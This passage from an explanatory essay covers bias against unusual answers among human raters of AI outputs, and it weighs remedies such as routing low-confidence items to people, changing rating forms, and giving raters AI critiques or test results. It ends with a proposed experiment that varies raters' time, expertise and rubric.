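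Another way to save money is to send human raters only the items that need them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which an AI fact-checker judged each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers up to 50 times. The share of matching verdicts served as its confidence. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of crowd raters.

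The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and the crowd was right on 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters judged about 25 sentences an hour and each sentence received five or six ratings, so the 280 sentences take about 61 hours of human work, compared with 419 for the full set.

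This saves money, but people would never see an unusual answer that the AI confidently misjudges. Sending only disputed pairs to experts has the same weakness. If five crowd raters each have a 60% chance of picking the patch, all five pick it 8% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, all five pick it 59% of the time, so a stronger shared bias produces fewer disputes. The developer should also send experts a random sample of undisputed pairs to estimate how often the crowd agrees on the wrong label.

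### Better questions on the rating form

Improving the rating form may cost less than hiring better raters. The form could ask whether each answer works before asking which is better. A rater who has marked both repairs as working would need some other reason to prefer the patch. The form could also require her to identify the fault behind a low score, as the professional translators did when they marked errors. "It changes too much" would not justify a low score unless she could name something the change breaks or makes worse.

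Asking raters to state their criteria before they choose may help. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, which suggests that reasons given afterwards may not explain the original choice. The paper recommends this remedy among others, but its experiments demonstrate the problem without testing the remedy.

If raters must name a specific fault before giving a low score, a non-expert who can't find the fault in a broken restructuring of a program would have to give it a high score. Letting her run the program helps only if she knows what to test. In Wen and colleagues' study, students could run the programs they judged but still approved many that were wrong. Trusted tests prepared by an expert would help more, but they add to the cost, and the expert has to make sure they don't reject valid repairs.

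Rubric writers could look at several working answers before choosing their criteria. The results-based rubric for the shop's program gave both repairs full marks, but its author had to consider repairs other than the patch. If a model writes a restructuring 10% of the time, a set of ten independent answers will not include one about 35% of the time. The author may therefore need to ask the model, or other programmers, for a different approach.

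Revising a rubric after seeing good answers can also backfire. Dong, Lin and Lee (*EduPanel*, 2026) developed an AI judge for teaching videos and cut its criteria from 24 to 10, after finding that good videos received nearly identical top scores on several of those they dropped. This makes it easier to distinguish good videos from one another. But for the shop's program, the same procedure could remove "passes all tests", which both repairs satisfy, and keep "adds an input check", which only the patch satisfies.

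### Critiques and explanations from an AI model

AI assistance could help raters understand approaches they don't recognize. Dong and colleagues tested their AI judge with 12 experts with teaching experience. The experts first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale.

This result probably makes the AI look better than it is. The researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments, and no comparison group scored the videos twice without help. The average error also excludes the items where the researchers had altered the AI's scores.

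Dong and colleagues used those altered scores to test whether experts would notice bad advice. They planted 26 usable errors, each at least two points from the AI's original score, and the experts recorded how far they agreed with each score they saw. Given one planted error and one correct score, the experts' ratings would rank the correct one higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, and the researchers had kept only errors that someone could verify from the video. A subtle fault in an unfamiliar program would probably be harder to catch.

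The kind of help raters get also matters. Jain and colleagues gave crowd raters ten versions of their fact-checker's output. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. With only search results and quoted evidence, they did better on sentences where the AI had low confidence. This raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, or about 38 more correct sentences. But as raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate.

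AI-written critiques have also had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by McAleese and others of CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI answers. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

For the restructuring, the equivalent of quoted evidence would be the test results and a record of what happens to an order without an address. A persuasive explanation is riskier because it could make a broken restructuring sound as good as a working one. In the same study by Wen and colleagues, the passage raters often accepted wrong answers that came with an argument. An AI critic trained on conventional labels could also add to the bias, for example by objecting that the restructuring changes too much.

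### Accepting more good answers and more bad ones

A remedy can make raters more willing to accept unusual answers without making them better at recognizing which ones work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a similar trade-off when people corrected labels suggested by an AI. People with more favourable views of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Sceptics corrected more mistakes but also changed more labels that were right, though they were more accurate overall.

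The table shows an invented example with 1,000 unusual answers. Raters using the original form reject most valid answers and accept few invalid ones. The second form requires them to name a fault before rejecting an answer, and the third gives them trusted test results.

| Rating form | Valid answers rejected | Invalid answers accepted | Correct verdicts if 400 are valid | Correct verdicts if 200 are valid |
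|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 700 | 800 |
| Must name a fault | 20% | 30% | 740 | 720 |
| Trusted test results | 20% | 5% | 890 | 920 |

Requiring raters to name a fault improves accuracy if 400 of the answers are valid and lowers it if only 200 are. A developer who reported only overall accuracy could therefore make the same form look like a success or a failure, depending on which answers were in the trial.

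Even with 400 valid answers, the change may do more harm than good. Raters accept 160 more valid answers but also 120 more invalid ones, and the invalid share of accepted answers rises from 27% to 36%. The change helps overall only if accepting an invalid answer does less than 1.33 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one. That may be true of story ideas, but probably not of medical advice. The test results reduce both errors, so they improve the labels however a developer weighs the two.

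Trials should report how often raters accept bad answers and how often they reject good ones, separately for conventional and unusual answers. Otherwise, a form that makes raters more lenient about everything could appear to reduce conventionality bias.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out which remedy is worth paying for, researchers could vary raters' time, expertise and rubric in one experiment. Programming tasks would suit it because tests can show whether an answer works. Raters would compare a conventional program with an unusual one, chosen by how often programmers use each approach. The accompanying explanations would match in length and tone.

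Specialists who take no further part in the study would run both programs with no time limit and confirm that they are equally good. Other programmers would then make the same small change to each program. The researchers would keep only pairs where the change took about as long in both programs, so that raters could not justify preferring the conventional one as easier to maintain.

Crowd raters and experienced programmers would judge the pairs under a time limit of 5 or 30 minutes, using either a steps rubric or a results rubric, for eight conditions in total. The researchers can randomly assign the time limit and rubric, but not expertise, so the two groups of raters may also differ in other ways.

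After applying the rubric, each rater would say whether each program works and which is better, with "equally good" as an option. These preferences would be a more useful measure than the rubric scores, because a steps rubric takes points off the unusual program by design. Counting a tie as half a vote for each program, fair raters would prefer the conventional one 50% of the time on average. Some additional pairs would include a broken program, either the conventional or the unusual one, to measure both kinds of error.

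| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| More time reduces the bias in experts but not in crowd raters | Crowd raters don't know what to check |
| More time reduces it equally in both groups | Hurry causes bias whatever the rater knows |
| More time reduces it with the results rubric but not the steps rubric | Raters follow the listed steps even when they have time to check |
| Experts are less biased than crowd raters with the results rubric, but equally biased with the steps rubric | The steps rubric cancels the benefit of expertise |
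| The bias disappears only in experts with 30 minutes and the results rubric | Any one of the three conditions is enough to cause bias |
| The bias is similar in every condition | Raters like what is familiar, or the pairs were not really equal |

The fifth result would matter most to developers, because they could wrongly conclude that the remedy does not work if they ran a trial that changed only one condition.

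Detecting such combinations takes many more judgements than the roughly 780 needed to test time limits alone. The researchers would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting that more time helps experts ten points more than it helps crowd raters, because they would be comparing two differences. Those judgements would take at most about 910 hours, or $17,000 at GlobalLogic's starting rates, although experienced programmers would probably cost more. Detecting a ten-point interaction among all three conditions would take about 12,500 judgements and up to 3,700 hours, so researchers might start by testing two conditions at a time.
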